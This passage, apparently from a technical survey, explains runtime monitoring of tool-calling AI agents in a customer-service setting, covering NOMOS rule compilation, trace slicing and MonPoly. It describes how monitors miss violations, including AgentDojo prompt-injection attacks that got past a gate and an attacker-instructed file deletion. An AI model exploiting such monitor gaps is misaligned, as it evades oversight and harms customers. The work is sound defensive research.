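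Mismatched identifiers cause false alarms under rules that require two events to concern the same person, and missed violations under rules in which an event should block the write. The rule for authorised representatives lets C1 act for C2 unless C2 has revoked the permission. If the permission uses C2's customer identifier but the revocation uses C2's email address, the monitor never matches the two, and C1 keeps access.

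The table shows how common mistakes affect the some-owner rule.

| Situation | Extractor's mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One customer has several identifiers | compares them as plain text | false alarm |
| Two customers share a phone number | treats the number as one person | missed violation |
| The shop merged two accounts | leaves the old identifier on old orders | false alarm |
| The shop merged two accounts after the conversation | treats them as one account during the conversation | missed violation |
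| A phone number has a new holder | still links it to the previous holder | false alarm on the new holder's orders, missed violation on the previous holder's |
| One call changes several records | emits an event for the first record only | missed violation |
| One call changes several records | puts the whole list in one event, which matches no owner | false alarm |
| The session determines whose record changes | emits no event because the call contains no identifier | missed violation |
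| The session determines whose record changes | assumes it is the customer the agent verified | missed violation |

For merged accounts, the extractor needs a list of old and new identifiers with the date of each merger. It converts an identifier only if the merger had already happened when the agent made the call. The same list can hold phone numbers and email addresses that passed from one person to another, with the dates. If the shop's lookup is out of date and returns the previous holder, the trace contains the wrong person, and converting identifiers does not fix the error.

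For a call that changes several orders, the extractor emits one write event per order. If the agent cancels O7 and O9 together, the monitor can accept the write to O7 and reject the write to O9, but a gate would have to refuse the whole call. A call such as "cancel all pending orders sent to this address" is harder because it doesn't list the orders. The extractor has to either run the same search in the store before the call or read the affected orders from the result, which is too late for a gate to block the call.

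When the session determines the target, as with a tool that changes "my address", the extractor has to get the account from the server's session data and know whose session it is. Sent's service takes a customer identifier from the authentication token, but that customer is the business using Sent, not the contact. An extractor that treated the token's customer as the owner of the contact's data would name the business instead of the contact in every event.

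### How NOMOS compiles a written policy

Writing rules and attaching them to tools by hand takes work for every new policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does much of this work automatically and a gate that enforces the resulting rules.

A NOMOS rule contains a condition, a list of tools and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while the condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until it holds. If the information needed to check the condition is missing, a precondition rule blocks the call, but a forbidden rule lets it through.

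The conditions come from a fixed vocabulary that people prepare for each domain. For every condition they write the code that evaluates it, and they list which tools can clear it and which arguments it reads. The compiler then works in four passes:

1. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model with 26 billion parameters proposes rules for each clause, using only statements of the form "block when this condition holds". It does this five times.
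3. Ordinary software checks each proposed rule against the tools' definitions and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A majority vote over the five rounds then removes unstable proposals.
4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

The checks in the third pass turned out to be necessary. The retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. This included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no agent could have helped anybody. The compiler found the fault by comparing the tools the rule blocked with the tools that can clear its condition, and it removed the two lookups from the rule.

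| Fault in the proposed rule | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would clear its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires the customer's confirmation for a read | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Uses a condition that no available tool can clear | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total repaired or rejected | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

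After the vote and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. Because each check covers only one rule at a time, two rules that block each other's tools can still pass and cause a deadlock.

Another fault came from mismatched argument names. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in text that an agent reads, one condition checked for unknown recipients by reading an argument called `recipient`. The compiler had attached this condition to tools without that argument, including an email tool that uses `recipients`, so the condition never fired for those tools. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded because of this fault. After an added check replaced the condition with a broader one, none succeeded. But it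 also blocked legitimate messages, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Where NOMOS gets its facts

The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. This avoids a weakness in Agent-C, where the agent itself records the customer's approval. NOMOS also limits each approval to one attempted write, so the agent has to ask again before it retries.

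Matching identifiers in a user's message can still produce false matches. In two of the AgentDojo runs, the gate treated the numbers 1 and 2 from a numbered list in the user's request as file identifiers, and let the agent delete files 1 and 2 on an attacker's instructions. Identifiers that include the record's type would have prevented this.

Yu and colleagues also warn that the gate relies on the structured fields in tool results, so an attacker who can write to those fields can cause it to make wrong decisions. An ownership table has the same weakness. If customers can add an order to their account by typing its number, owns(C1, O9) is poor evidence that C1 placed the order.

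### Replaying recorded conversations

Some faulty rules pass every structural check. In a telecom test, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues catch such mistakes by replaying conversations recorded without the gate. For each combination of a rule and a tool, they count how many calls the rule would have refused in conversations where the agent completed its task. The test flags a rule if that share reaches 90%. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), so the test flags it. The same condition would have refused none of 44 calls to the tool that reactivates a phone line, so it could stay attached to that tool.

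No airline or retail rule reached the 90% threshold. The highest refusal rates were 5 of 6 calls for booking a flight and 12 of 38 for cancelling a retail order. Most of the refusals came from the agent making two writes after a single confirmation. The test depends on the benchmark's scoring, which can pass a conversation that contains a violation. It also detects only rules that refuse too much, so it would miss a rule that allows refunds on strangers' orders.

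### The fall in violations

Yu and colleagues measured the gate's effect by applying a separate set of handwritten reference rules, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, to the recorded writes. The agent in these tests used the same small model as the compiler.

| Domain | Gate | Writes that broke a reference rule | Share | Share if one "yes" covers several announced writes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
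| Airline | no | 234 of 353 | 66.3% | 36.8% | 39.2% |
| Airline | yes | 3 of 116 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail | no | 188 of 611 | 30.8% | 13.6% | 52.4% |
| Retail | yes | 40 of 582 | 6.9% | 5.3% | 50.2% |

The fall is large under both readings of the confirmation rule, although the unguarded agent looks much worse under the stricter one. On airline tasks, the agent with the gate made a third as many writes but still completed at least as many tasks. The small drop in completed retail tasks is within the margin of error.

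Yu and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 of the writes, and it agreed with the reference rules on only about half of them. The transcripts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of the 77 disagreements, for example when it judged a 23-hour-old booking too old for the 24-hour cancellation period. Most of the others were about how to interpret the confirmation rule. Three exposed gaps in the retail reference rules, and closing those gaps raised the gated retail rate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

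### Whether the authentication rule compares owners

The retail rule that matters most for the running example blocks ten tools while the condition `user_not_authenticated` is true. These are all seven write tools and the three that look up orders, customer profiles and product details. The code that evaluates the condition is proprietary, so readers can't tell from the paper whether it compares the authenticated customer with the order's owner.

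The list of tools strongly suggests that the condition does not compare owners. To do so, it would have to read the order number from the call. The compiler removes a tool from a rule if the tool has none of the arguments that the condition reads, yet the rule still covers `get_product_details`, which takes a product number. A condition that also read product numbers would keep that tool, but a product has no owner to compare. Most likely, the condition reads no arguments and checks only whether some lookup has succeeded, which makes the rule order-only.

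The other four retail rules don't check ownership either. They cover the number of items, the order's status and the customer's confirmation. NOMOS would therefore probably let the agent refund O9 after verifying C1, as long as the order had arrived and C1 confirmed. The policy's ban on requests about other users produced no rule.

The lower retail violation rate is not evidence against this. The 40 remaining violations concerned refund destinations, exchanges of an item for itself, missing confirmations and missing order lookups. None was a write to the wrong account, but Yu and colleagues do not say whether their reference rules check ownership. If the rules don't, a refund on a stranger's order would count as compliant.

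*Soteria* (2026) describes another system for enforcing rules on tool calls and lists its six authentication rules for the same shop. These rules check only the sequence of calls. Each requires the agent to have called one of the two lookup tools before a particular write, but does not check the lookup's result or who owns the order. The rule language can compare data across calls, since the system's rules on order status match the order number in a write with the one in an earlier call, but the authentication rules do not do this.

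An ownership check in NOMOS would need a new condition in the vocabulary, such as `owner_authenticated`, that reads the order number and looks it up in the ownership table. The language model could then select it for the clause about other users. The condition should be a precondition, so that the gate blocks a refund when the order has no recorded owner.

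## Sorting events by customer with parametric trace slicing

The extractor's events include customers and orders, but an ordinary monitor, such as a small state machine, reads only event names. Parametric trace slicing sorts the events into short traces, one for each combination of customer and order, and runs a copy of the monitor on each. Roşu and Chen (2012) worked out the method in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* for Java programs, where the values are objects in memory instead of customers and orders.

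In one of their examples, which is close to the identity duty, a server must authenticate each key before using it. The server authenticates k1 and k3, uses k3, uses k2, and only then authenticates k2. A monitor that ignored the keys would accept this, because an authentication came first. A monitor that sorts events by key reports a violation at the first use of k2, because the events for k2 begin with "use, authenticate".

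### Bindings and slices

In Roşu and Chen's notation, an event has a name and a binding, which gives values to some, all or none of the rule's variables. The identity rule has one variable for the customer and one for the order. A lookup that returns C1 becomes verify⟨C1⟩, which gives the order no value. The extractor adds the order's owner to each write, so the refund on O7 becomes write⟨C1, O7⟩. The empty binding ⟨⟩ gives no values.

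Two bindings are compatible if they agree on every variable that both assign. ⟨C1⟩ is compatible with ⟨C1, O7⟩ but not with ⟨C2, O9⟩. ⟨O9⟩ is compatible with both ⟨C1⟩ and ⟨C2⟩, although those two are not compatible with each other. Joining two compatible bindings produces one with the values of both, so ⟨C1⟩ and ⟨O7⟩ give ⟨C1, O7⟩.

Roşu and Chen call one binding less informative than another if the other has all the same values and possibly more, so every binding counts as less informative than itself. For example, the bindings less informative than ⟨C1, O7⟩ are ⟨⟩, ⟨C1⟩, ⟨O7⟩ and ⟨C1, O7⟩ itself.

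The slice of a trace for a binding b keeps each event whose binding b contains, and then drops the values:

```
slice of the empty trace for b  =  the empty trace

slice of (trace, e⟨a⟩) for b    =  (slice of trace for b), e   if b contains a
                                =  slice of trace for b        otherwise
```

The running example is now verify⟨C1⟩, write⟨C1, O7⟩, write⟨C2, O9⟩. A monitor that simply dropped the values would read "verify write write" and accept. Slicing gives:

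| Binding | Events it keeps | Slice |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨C1⟩ | verify⟨C1⟩ | verify |
| ⟨C1, O7⟩ | verify⟨C1⟩, write⟨C1, O7⟩ | verify write |
| ⟨C2, O9⟩ | write⟨C2, O9⟩ | write |

The last slice has a write and no verification, which is the violation.

Dropping the values too early can also cause false alarms. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule against checking a file's permissions and then opening the file, because an attacker could swap the file in between. In the paper's example, a program checks file f2, opens f1, checks f2 again and then checks f1. Without the file names, the first two events look like a violation. Slicing by file gives "open check" for f1 and "check check" for f2, and neither breaks the rule.

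The slice for ⟨C1⟩ leaves out write⟨C1, O7⟩ because that event specifies an order and ⟨C1⟩ does not. This keeps events about different orders in separate slices. Suppose every write uses up one confirmation, and C1 confirms refunds on O7 and O8 before the agent makes either refund. If the slice for ⟨C1⟩ included all of C1's orders, it would be "verify confirm confirm write write". A state machine that tracks only whether an unused confirmation exists would reject the second write. It accepts the slices for ⟨C1, O7⟩ and ⟨C1, O8⟩, which are both "verify confirm write".

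### A state machine for one customer and one order

The rule writer can now write the rule as if the shop had a single customer with a single order. A machine with three states is enough:

| Current state | After "verify" | After "write" |
|---|---|---|
| unverified (start) | verified | violation |
| verified | verified | verified |
| violation | violation | violation |

The monitor runs a separate copy of this machine on each slice. The slice "verify write" ends in the verified state, and the slice "write" ends in violation. Each binding gets its own verdict, so the monitor can report ⟨C2, O9⟩ and a reviewer knows which customer and order to look at.

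The underlying rule can be a state machine, a temporal formula, a regular expression or a grammar, because Roşu and Chen define slicing independently of the language the rule is written in.

An event with the empty binding goes into every slice, because every binding contains ⟨⟩, so it suits events that affect every customer. For example, to make verifications lapse when the caller changes, the rule writer adds an event caller_changed⟨⟩ that moves the machine from verified back to unverified.

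### Processing each event as it arrives

Following the definition literally would mean rereading the trace for every binding. Roşu and Chen's online algorithm reads each event once and stores no slices. It keeps a table with the current state of the machine for each binding. At the start, the table has one entry, ⟨⟩, in the unverified state. For each new event, the monitor does the following:

1. It joins the event's binding with every compatible binding in the table. The results are the entries to update.
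2. For each of these, it finds the most informative binding already in the table that the entry contains. For an existing entry, this is the entry itself.
3. It takes that binding's state and moves it one step according to the event's name.
4. It stores the new state and reports any violation.

The table below shows the states after each event in the running example, followed by a late verification of C2.

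| Binding | Start | verify⟨C1⟩ | write⟨C1, O7⟩ | write⟨C2, O9⟩ | verify⟨C2⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟩ | unverified | unverified | unverified | unverified | unverified |
| ⟨C1⟩ | | verified | verified | verified | verified |
| ⟨C1, O7⟩ | | | verified | verified | verified |
| ⟨C2, O9⟩ | | | | **violation** | violation |
| ⟨C2⟩ | | | | | verified |

When verify⟨C1⟩ arrives, the only entry is ⟨⟩, and joining it with the event's binding ⟨C1⟩ gives ⟨C1⟩. The new entry copies the unverified state from ⟨⟩, and "verify" then changes that state to verified.

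The binding of write⟨C1, O7⟩ is compatible with both ⟨⟩ and ⟨C1⟩, and joining it with either gives ⟨C1, O7⟩. The most informative existing binding contained in ⟨C1, O7⟩ is ⟨C1⟩, so ⟨C1, O7⟩ starts from the verified state and the write is allowed.

The binding of write⟨C2, O9⟩ is compatible only with ⟨⟩, because the other entries name C1. It therefore starts in the unverified state, and "write" moves it to violation.

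The late verify⟨C2⟩ updates two entries. ⟨C2⟩ is new and becomes verified. ⟨C2, O9⟩ also receives the event but stays in violation, because the machine has no transition out of that state. The monitor should report an entry only when it enters violation. If it printed a message for every updated entry in that state, it would report the same refund twice.

If the agent then refunds O6, another of C2's orders, the new entry ⟨C2, O6⟩ starts from ⟨C2⟩ and the monitor accepts the refund. That result matches the some-owner rule, which also allows writes for a second verified customer.

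### Why a new entry copies the most informative one

A new entry must start in the state that its slice would have reached if the monitor had tracked it from the beginning. Roşu and Chen prove that this is the state of the most informative existing binding that the new one contains. If ⟨C1, O7⟩ had copied its state from ⟨⟩ instead of ⟨C1⟩, it would have started as unverified, and the monitor would have rejected a legitimate refund.

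The proof requires the table to contain every possible join of the bindings that have appeared. The running example does not show why, because each write already carries both values. Suppose the rule also requires an order to arrive before it is refunded, and the delivery event names only the order. The trace is verify⟨C1⟩, deliver⟨O7⟩, write⟨C1, O7⟩.

After the first two events, ⟨C1⟩ has the slice "verify" and ⟨O7⟩ has the slice "deliver". Neither slice contains the whole history of C1's order, so when deliver⟨O7⟩ arrives, the monitor also joins ⟨O7⟩ with ⟨C1⟩ to create ⟨C1, O7⟩, whose slice is "verify deliver". The refund then updates this entry.

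*A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (Reger, 2017) gives a shorter version of the algorithm. It goes through the table from the largest bindings to the smallest and creates a join only if the table doesn't already have it. The first binding to produce a new join is therefore the most informative one, so the monitor doesn't have to search for it separately.

### How large the table gets

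The basic algorithm compares every event with the whole table. Roşu and Chen's faster version keeps an index that lists, for each binding, the larger entries that contain it. If the agent verifies C1 a second time, the monitor looks up ⟨C1⟩, finds ⟨C1, O7⟩ in the index, and updates only those two entries. A new binding takes more work, because the monitor searches the index under every smaller binding inside it. A binding with n values contains 2ⁿ bindings, counting itself and ⟨⟩, so the binding for a write with a customer and an order contains only four.

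The index speeds up the search but doesn't stop the table from growing. Roşu and Chen point out that any monitor for the authentication rule must store every authenticated key, since the server may use any of them later. The number of keys is unlimited, so on a long enough trace the monitor gets slower and eventually runs out of memory.

The table's growth also depends on which values the events include. Suppose one log from the τ²-bench shop contains a lookup for each of its 500 customers and a delivery for each of its 1,000 orders. If the delivery events include only the order, the table has an entry for each of the 500,000 possible customer-order pairs. If every order has one owner and the delivery events also include that owner, the table needs only 1,000 pairs.

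For the identity rule alone, a developer can replace the table with a set of verified customers. A lookup adds a customer to the set, and a write to an order is a violation if the order's owner is not in the set. The set and the table give the same verdicts until an order's first violation. After that, the order's table entry stays in violation, but the set allows writes to the order once the agent has verified its owner. Slicing is more useful for rules that also track events for each order, such as confirmations and deliveries.

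### Clearing the table when a conversation ends

Monitors for Java programs can rely on garbage collection, which frees the memory of objects the program can no longer reach. Roşu and Chen describe two tools that use it, JavaMOP and its commercial successor, RV. JavaMOP turns rules into monitoring code and inserts it into a Java program.

They illustrate the difference with a rule about iterators, which are objects that step through the items of a collection. A program must not change a collection and then keep using an old iterator over it. If the program drops the iterator but keeps the collection, JavaMOP keeps the entry for the pair, because it discards an entry only when all its objects are gone. RV discards the entry immediately, because only a further use of the iterator could break the rule. If the program drops the collection but keeps the iterator, RV has to keep the entry.

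Customer identifiers and order numbers do not become unreachable in this way, because they are text and somebody can type O9 into a chat at any time. But a verification counts only in the conversation where it happened, so instead of relying on garbage collection, the monitor can keep a separate table for each conversation and delete it when the conversation ends.

In a log that mixes conversations, every binding also needs the conversation identifier, as in the formulas above. When conversation K1 ends, the monitor deletes every entry that contains K1.

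Reger proposes something similar for Java. An analysis of the program's code finds the points where an object becomes unreachable and adds an explicit "garbage" event there, which the rule's state machine can use like any other event. The proposal had no implementation in 2017, and finding such points in code is difficult. A chat system doesn't need this analysis because it already detects when a conversation ends.

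An end event also lets a monitor detect violations of duties that otherwise have no bad prefix. In Reger's example, a program that opens a file must eventually close it. While the file is reachable, the program might still close it, but if the file becomes garbage while open, the violation is final. Similarly, if every refund request must get an answer, a request still unanswered when the conversation ends is a violation.

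Deleting entries is safe only if later conversations never reuse an identifier. Reger found this problem in recorded Java traces, where a new object can have the same identity code as one that no longer exists. If a chat system reuses session numbers and the log has no end events, the monitor could accept a refund because of a verification from an earlier conversation with the same number.

### Measurements in Java

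Roşu and Chen tested JavaMOP and RV on a standard set of Java programs with rules about collections and iterators. The hardest case was bloat, a program that creates more than 900,000 iterators. Under the rule about changing a collection, it produced 81 million events and 1.9 million monitor entries.

| | Added run time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| bloat without monitoring | | 4.9 MB |
| with RV | 251% | 79.0 MB |
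| with JavaMOP | 569% | 146.8 MB |
| with Tracematches | 19,194% | 7.7 MB |

Tracematches, the fastest competing system that Roşu and Chen knew of, used far less memory but took about 190 times as long as the unmonitored program. JavaMOP added about 20 seconds for 81 million events, or a quarter of a microsecond per event on a Pentium 4. The increase looks large relative to the program's own running time because the program does little else between events. For an agent that makes a few tool calls per conversation, slicing takes negligible time.

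The new algorithm also removed a restriction that would have ruled out the identity rule. Earlier versions of JavaMOP worked only if the first event in each slice gave values to all the variables, but the slice for ⟨C1, O7⟩ starts with verify⟨C1⟩, which gives no value for the order.

### PyMOP

Shen and colleagues built PyMOP, which applies the method to Python programs. One component turns a rule into a monitor, another changes the running program so that chosen function calls produce events, and a third creates and discards the monitors and sends them events. Users can write rules as state machines, regular expressions, grammars or two kinds of temporal formula.

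PyMOP offers four online algorithms. Shen and colleagues compared them on the unit tests of 1,463 open-source projects, simultaneously monitoring 73 rules about the correct use of Python and its libraries. The table shows the run time as a multiple of the time without monitoring.

| Algorithm | Method | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | the basic table | 9.08 | 33.96 | 5,500 |
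| C | adds the index of larger bindings | 6.61 | 17.15 | 879 |
| C+ | creates entries only at events the rule writer chooses | 6.60 | 16.70 | 880 |
| D | analyses the rule first and skips entries that cannot matter | 5.78 | 12.33 | 849 |

These multiples are high partly because the tests are short, with the median project's taking 1.1 seconds without monitoring. D was the only algorithm that worked on every project. It was the fastest on 996 of the 1,437 projects where all four succeeded, but on 849 of those projects the choice of algorithm changed the time by no more than two seconds. The median project produced 2,221 events, far more than a typical refund conversation would, so even the basic table should be fast enough for a shop.

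Discarding monitors early also made little difference. It changed the running time by no more than half a second in 1,290 of 1,363 projects. Of the other 73, 34 ran faster and 39 ran slower. Short runs rarely accumulate enough entries to justify the extra checks.

PyMOP also has an offline algorithm, which builds the slices from a recorded trace. On 68 of the most demanding projects, it multiplied the run time by 95 on average, compared with 11 for the online algorithm D. So a team that scores recorded conversations could probably do it faster by feeding the log to an online algorithm one event at a time.

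Shen and colleagues report that PyMOP is up to 1,168 times faster than DynaPyt, another system for analysing running Python programs. Most of the advantage comes from how PyMOP attaches to the program. Over 840 projects, attaching took 590 seconds with PyMOP and 29,382 with DynaPyt, while monitoring took 8,430 and 9,003. DynaPyt was slower even though it covered less code. An agent's tool calls already pass through software that can log them, so a shop would gain little from PyMOP's faster way of attaching.

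The researchers inspected 240 distinct violations by hand. They judged 121 to be real bugs and 103 to be false alarms, and could not settle the other 16 in the time available. Correct slicing does not prevent these false alarms, which came from rules that were too strict, legitimate uses the rule writers had not expected, and events PyMOP had missed.

A shop using PyMOP would have to load it before any customer lookups, because PyMOP runs as part of a testing tool and misses everything that happens before that tool loads it. If it missed the lookup of C1, it would reject C1's refund. The rule writer also has to make both "verify" and "write" events create entries. In the rule about file permissions, only the permission check creates them. If only "verify" created entries in the identity rule, algorithm C+ would have no entry for the refund on O9, and the monitor would miss it.

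### Events with missing or mismatched values

Slicing places each event using only its values, so a missing value changes which slices receive it. Suppose the extractor emits verify⟨⟩ instead of verify⟨C1⟩. The event goes into every slice, including the one for ⟨C2, O9⟩, which now contains "verify write". The monitor therefore accepts the refund, and the entity-bound rule behaves like the order-only rule.

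A write event that doesn't name the order's owner causes a different problem. After verify⟨C1⟩, the event write⟨O9⟩ creates the entry ⟨O9⟩, whose slice is "write", and the entry ⟨C1, O9⟩, whose slice is "verify write". The monitor reports a violation for ⟨O9⟩, but it would also report one for O7, so every legitimate refund triggers an alarm. A developer might stop these alarms by ignoring entries that have no customer, but then only ⟨C1, O9⟩ remains, and the monitor accepts the refund on another customer's order.

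Slicing also depends on how the tool decides that two values are equal. Reger notes that slicing tools usually treat two values as equal only if they are the same object in memory. This works for iterators but not for customers, because two tool results can each contain the text "C1" as separate objects, and the tool would treat them as two customers. A monitor for tool calls must compare the text itself.

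### Rules that need more than one slice

The monitor checks each slice separately, and Roşu and Chen allow variables only at the outermost level of a rule. The some-owner rule does not fit this form because it has "there is a customer" inside its requirement. Slicing therefore brings back the every-owner rule, with both of its faults. If C1 and C3 own order O5 together, the extractor emits write⟨C1, O5⟩ and write⟨C3, O5⟩. After a lookup of C1, the slice for ⟨C3, O5⟩ contains only "write", so the monitor rejects the refund. An order with no owner produces no write event, so the monitor accepts any refund on it.

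The extractor can fix both problems. For an order without an owner, it emits write⟨nobody, O4⟩, and the monitor rejects the write because no lookup returns "nobody". For a joint order, it treats the owners together as an extra account, J5. A lookup of C1 or C3 then also produces verify⟨J5⟩, and the extractor emits the refund as write⟨J5, O5⟩. This works only if the extractor knows all of a customer's joint accounts at the time of the lookup.

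The one-customer rule is harder to repair. It compares two customers, c and d, and forbids the agent from verifying both. A lookup produces one event with one binding, so it can give a value to c or to d but not to both. The trace verify⟨C1⟩, verify⟨C2⟩ splits into two slices that each contain only "verify", and neither breaks a rule. JavaMOP and similar tools also fix one list of variables for each event name, so they would need a separate name for a write with no owner. Roşu and Chen's algorithms do not need fixed lists, but each event still has a single binding.

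Quantified event automata, which Reger and four colleagues introduced in 2012, remove this restriction. One call can count as several events, so the lookup of C1 can give a value to c in one slice and to d in another. The automata also have free variables, which store values from events without affecting the slicing, and guards, conditions that must hold before the machine changes state.

These additions let one machine per conversation cover the one-customer rule, joint orders and orders without an owner. In the version below, each write lists all the order's owners, and the free variable v stores the verified customer.

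| Current state | Event | Guard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | verify(c) | none | store c in v and move to serving |
| start | write(owners, r) | none | violation |
| serving | verify(c) | c = v | stay in serving |
| serving | verify(c) | c ≠ v | violation |
| serving | write(owners, r) | v is in owners | stay in serving |
| serving | write(owners, r) | v is not in owners | violation |

After a lookup of C1, this machine accepts a refund on the joint order O5. It rejects refunds on O9, whose only owner is C2, and on O4, whose list of owners is empty. It also rejects a lookup of C2 before any refund takes place.

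MarQ is a monitoring tool for these automata. In *From Parametric Trace Slicing to Rule Systems*, Reger and Rydeheard (2018) translate the automata into rule systems, another way of writing monitors, to compare how the two handle data. MonPoly instead accepts "there is a customer" anywhere in a formula.

Guards make it harder to tell when a monitor can discard an entry. For a plain state machine, a tool only has to check whether any path leads from the current state to a violation. Reger notes that if the machine has guards, the tool also has to work out whether any values could satisfy the conditions along the path. A chat monitor can skip this analysis because it deletes its entries when the conversation ends.

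## Monitoring rules that compare data across events

Trace slicing gives each customer and order a separate state machine, so it doesn't suit rules that compare two customers. A first-order monitor instead builds a table for each part of the formula, listing the values that currently make that part true. It then combines these tables much as a database answers a query. MonPoly, whose notation the formulas above use, works this way.

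### The tables for the running example

In the negated form that MonPoly takes, the some-owner rule becomes:

```
write(r) AND NOT (EXISTS c. owns(c, r) AND (ONCE verified(c)))
```

The log for the running example has a timestamp in seconds on each line:

```
@0   verified (C1)
@60  write (O7) owns (C1,O7)
@120 write (O9) owns (C2,O9)
```

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, set out the algorithm. It starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outwards, with one table operation for each logical word:

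- AND joins two tables, keeping the combinations of rows that agree on every shared variable.
- EXISTS c deletes the column for c.
- AND NOT removes the rows of the first table that match a row of the second.
- ONCE adds the new rows to those from earlier events.

| Part of the formula | After verified(C1) | After write(O7) | After write(O9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE verified(c) | C1 | C1 | C1 |
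| owns(c, r) | empty | (C1, O7) | (C2, O9) |
| owns(c, r) AND (ONCE verified(c)) | empty | (C1, O7) | empty |
| the same after EXISTS c | empty | O7 | empty |
| write(r) | empty | O7 | O9 |
| whole formula | empty | empty | **O9** |

At the last event, the ONCE table still contains only C1, while the ownership relation links O9 to C2. The join finds no customer in both tables, so there is nothing to remove from the write table. O9 remains, and MonPoly reports it with its time:

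```
@120. (time-point 2): (O9)
```

The report doesn't name C2, because EXISTS deleted the customer column. Putting owns(c, r) at the front of the formula would add the owner to the report, but the monitor would miss writes to orders that have no owner. Looking up the owner after the report is safer.

A write and its ownership facts must be at the same time point, which means on the same line of MonPoly's log. If owns(C1, O7) were on the next line, the ownership table would be empty when the monitor checked write(O7), and every legitimate refund would cause an alarm. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts all the facts from one tool call at one time point, and warns that splitting them can also distort time limits without producing an error message.

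An extractor still has to produce this log from the tool calls. *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* (2023) adds records and other structured data to the formula language and includes a monitor that reads JSON directly. That would save some conversion work, but a developer would still have to decide which calls count as verification.

### Why negation needs values to work on

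After the agent has verified C1, NOT verified(c) is true of C2, C3 and every other piece of text that could be a customer identifier, and no table can list them all. MonPoly therefore allows AND NOT only when the part before it supplies values for the variables in the negated part. This means that every variable in the negated part must also occur in the positive part, as Schneider, Basin and colleagues state in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*.

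Suppose a rule writer tries to express the order-only rule as:

```
write(r) AND NOT (ONCE verified(c))
```

A refund on O7 would match this formula once for every customer the agent has not verified, giving infinitely many violations. MonPoly rejects the formula before reading the log and prints the part that caused the problem. Writing NOT (ONCE EXISTS c. verified(c)) fixes the formula, because the negated part then has no free variable.

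Two of the formulas given earlier need similar changes. The rule that allows writes only for the last verified customer contains this condition:

```
(NOT EXISTS d. (verified(d) AND NOT d = c)) SINCE verified(c)
```

When the agent verifies C2, the part after the first NOT is true for every c except C2. Adding ONCE verified(c) restricts c to customers who have already appeared in the log:

```
(NOT EXISTS d. (verified(d) AND (ONCE verified(c)) AND NOT d = c))
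  SINCE verified(c)
```

The meaning stays the same, because SINCE checks its left side only at events after verified(c), when ONCE verified(c) is already true.

The rule for authorised representatives contains "p = c OR ...", and p = c is true of infinitely many pairs. The rule writer can split it into two alternatives that each start from known values:

```
(owns(c, r) AND (ONCE verified(c)))
OR
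(EXISTS p. owns(c, r) AND (ONCE verified(p)) AND
  ((NOT revoked(c, p)) SINCE authorised(c, p)))
```

MonPoly automatically tries some rewrites, but Basin and colleagues show that these can't turn every formula into one it accepts. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) widens the set of formulas that a related monitor, VeriMon, accepts.

DejaVu, described by Havelund, Peled and Ulus in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, avoids the restriction by storing each set of values as a binary decision diagram (BDD). It numbers the values in the order they appear and writes each number in binary. With two bits, C1 might be 00 and C2 might be 01. A BDD is a compact graph that takes these bits and returns 1 if the value is in the set and 0 if it is not. Swapping the 0s and 1s at the ends of the graph gives the set of all other values.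 Unused numbers stand for customers who have not appeared yet, so the result is correct for them too.

One of the paper's rules allows a program to close a file only if it opened that file earlier, and the identity rule has the same form. The version of DejaVu in the paper can't express time limits or arithmetic, but MonPoly supports both.

### What a time window does to memory

Only the temporal operators need memory between events. For ONCE and SINCE, MonPoly's algorithm keeps a list of tables, each with the timestamp of the event that produced it. The monitor can delete a table once it is too old for the operator's time window. In the earlier fifteen-minute example, the monitor deletes the table from minute 0 before it checks the refund at minute 40, so the join finds no verified customer.

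When ONCE has no window, the monitor never deletes a customer. *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* contrasts this with monitoring formulas without data, which needs only a fixed amount of memory. Basin and colleagues proved in 2008 that, for a restricted class of formulas, the monitor's memory grows at most polynomially with the amount of data in the trace so far. For the some-owner rule, the monitor stores only the verified customers, so it needs very little memory for a single conversation.

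A monitor that reads the shop's whole log for months needs a way to forget. The events then include the conversation identifier k, and the rule writer can replace ONCE verified(k, c) with:

```
(NOT ended(k)) SINCE verified(k, c)
```

As with slicing, the monitor then clears a conversation's rows from the stored tables when the conversation ends. *BDDs on the run* describes how DejaVu can automatically find and discard values that can no longer affect the verdict.

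Windows also allow rules about totals, such as a limit on one customer's refunds over 30 days. MonPoly can add up the amounts for each customer, but its tables are sets, so identical rows merge. In an example from the 2015 paper, Bob withdraws 9, 3 and 3, and the sum is 12 instead of 15. Two equal refunds to C1 would merge too, unless each event had its own identifier.

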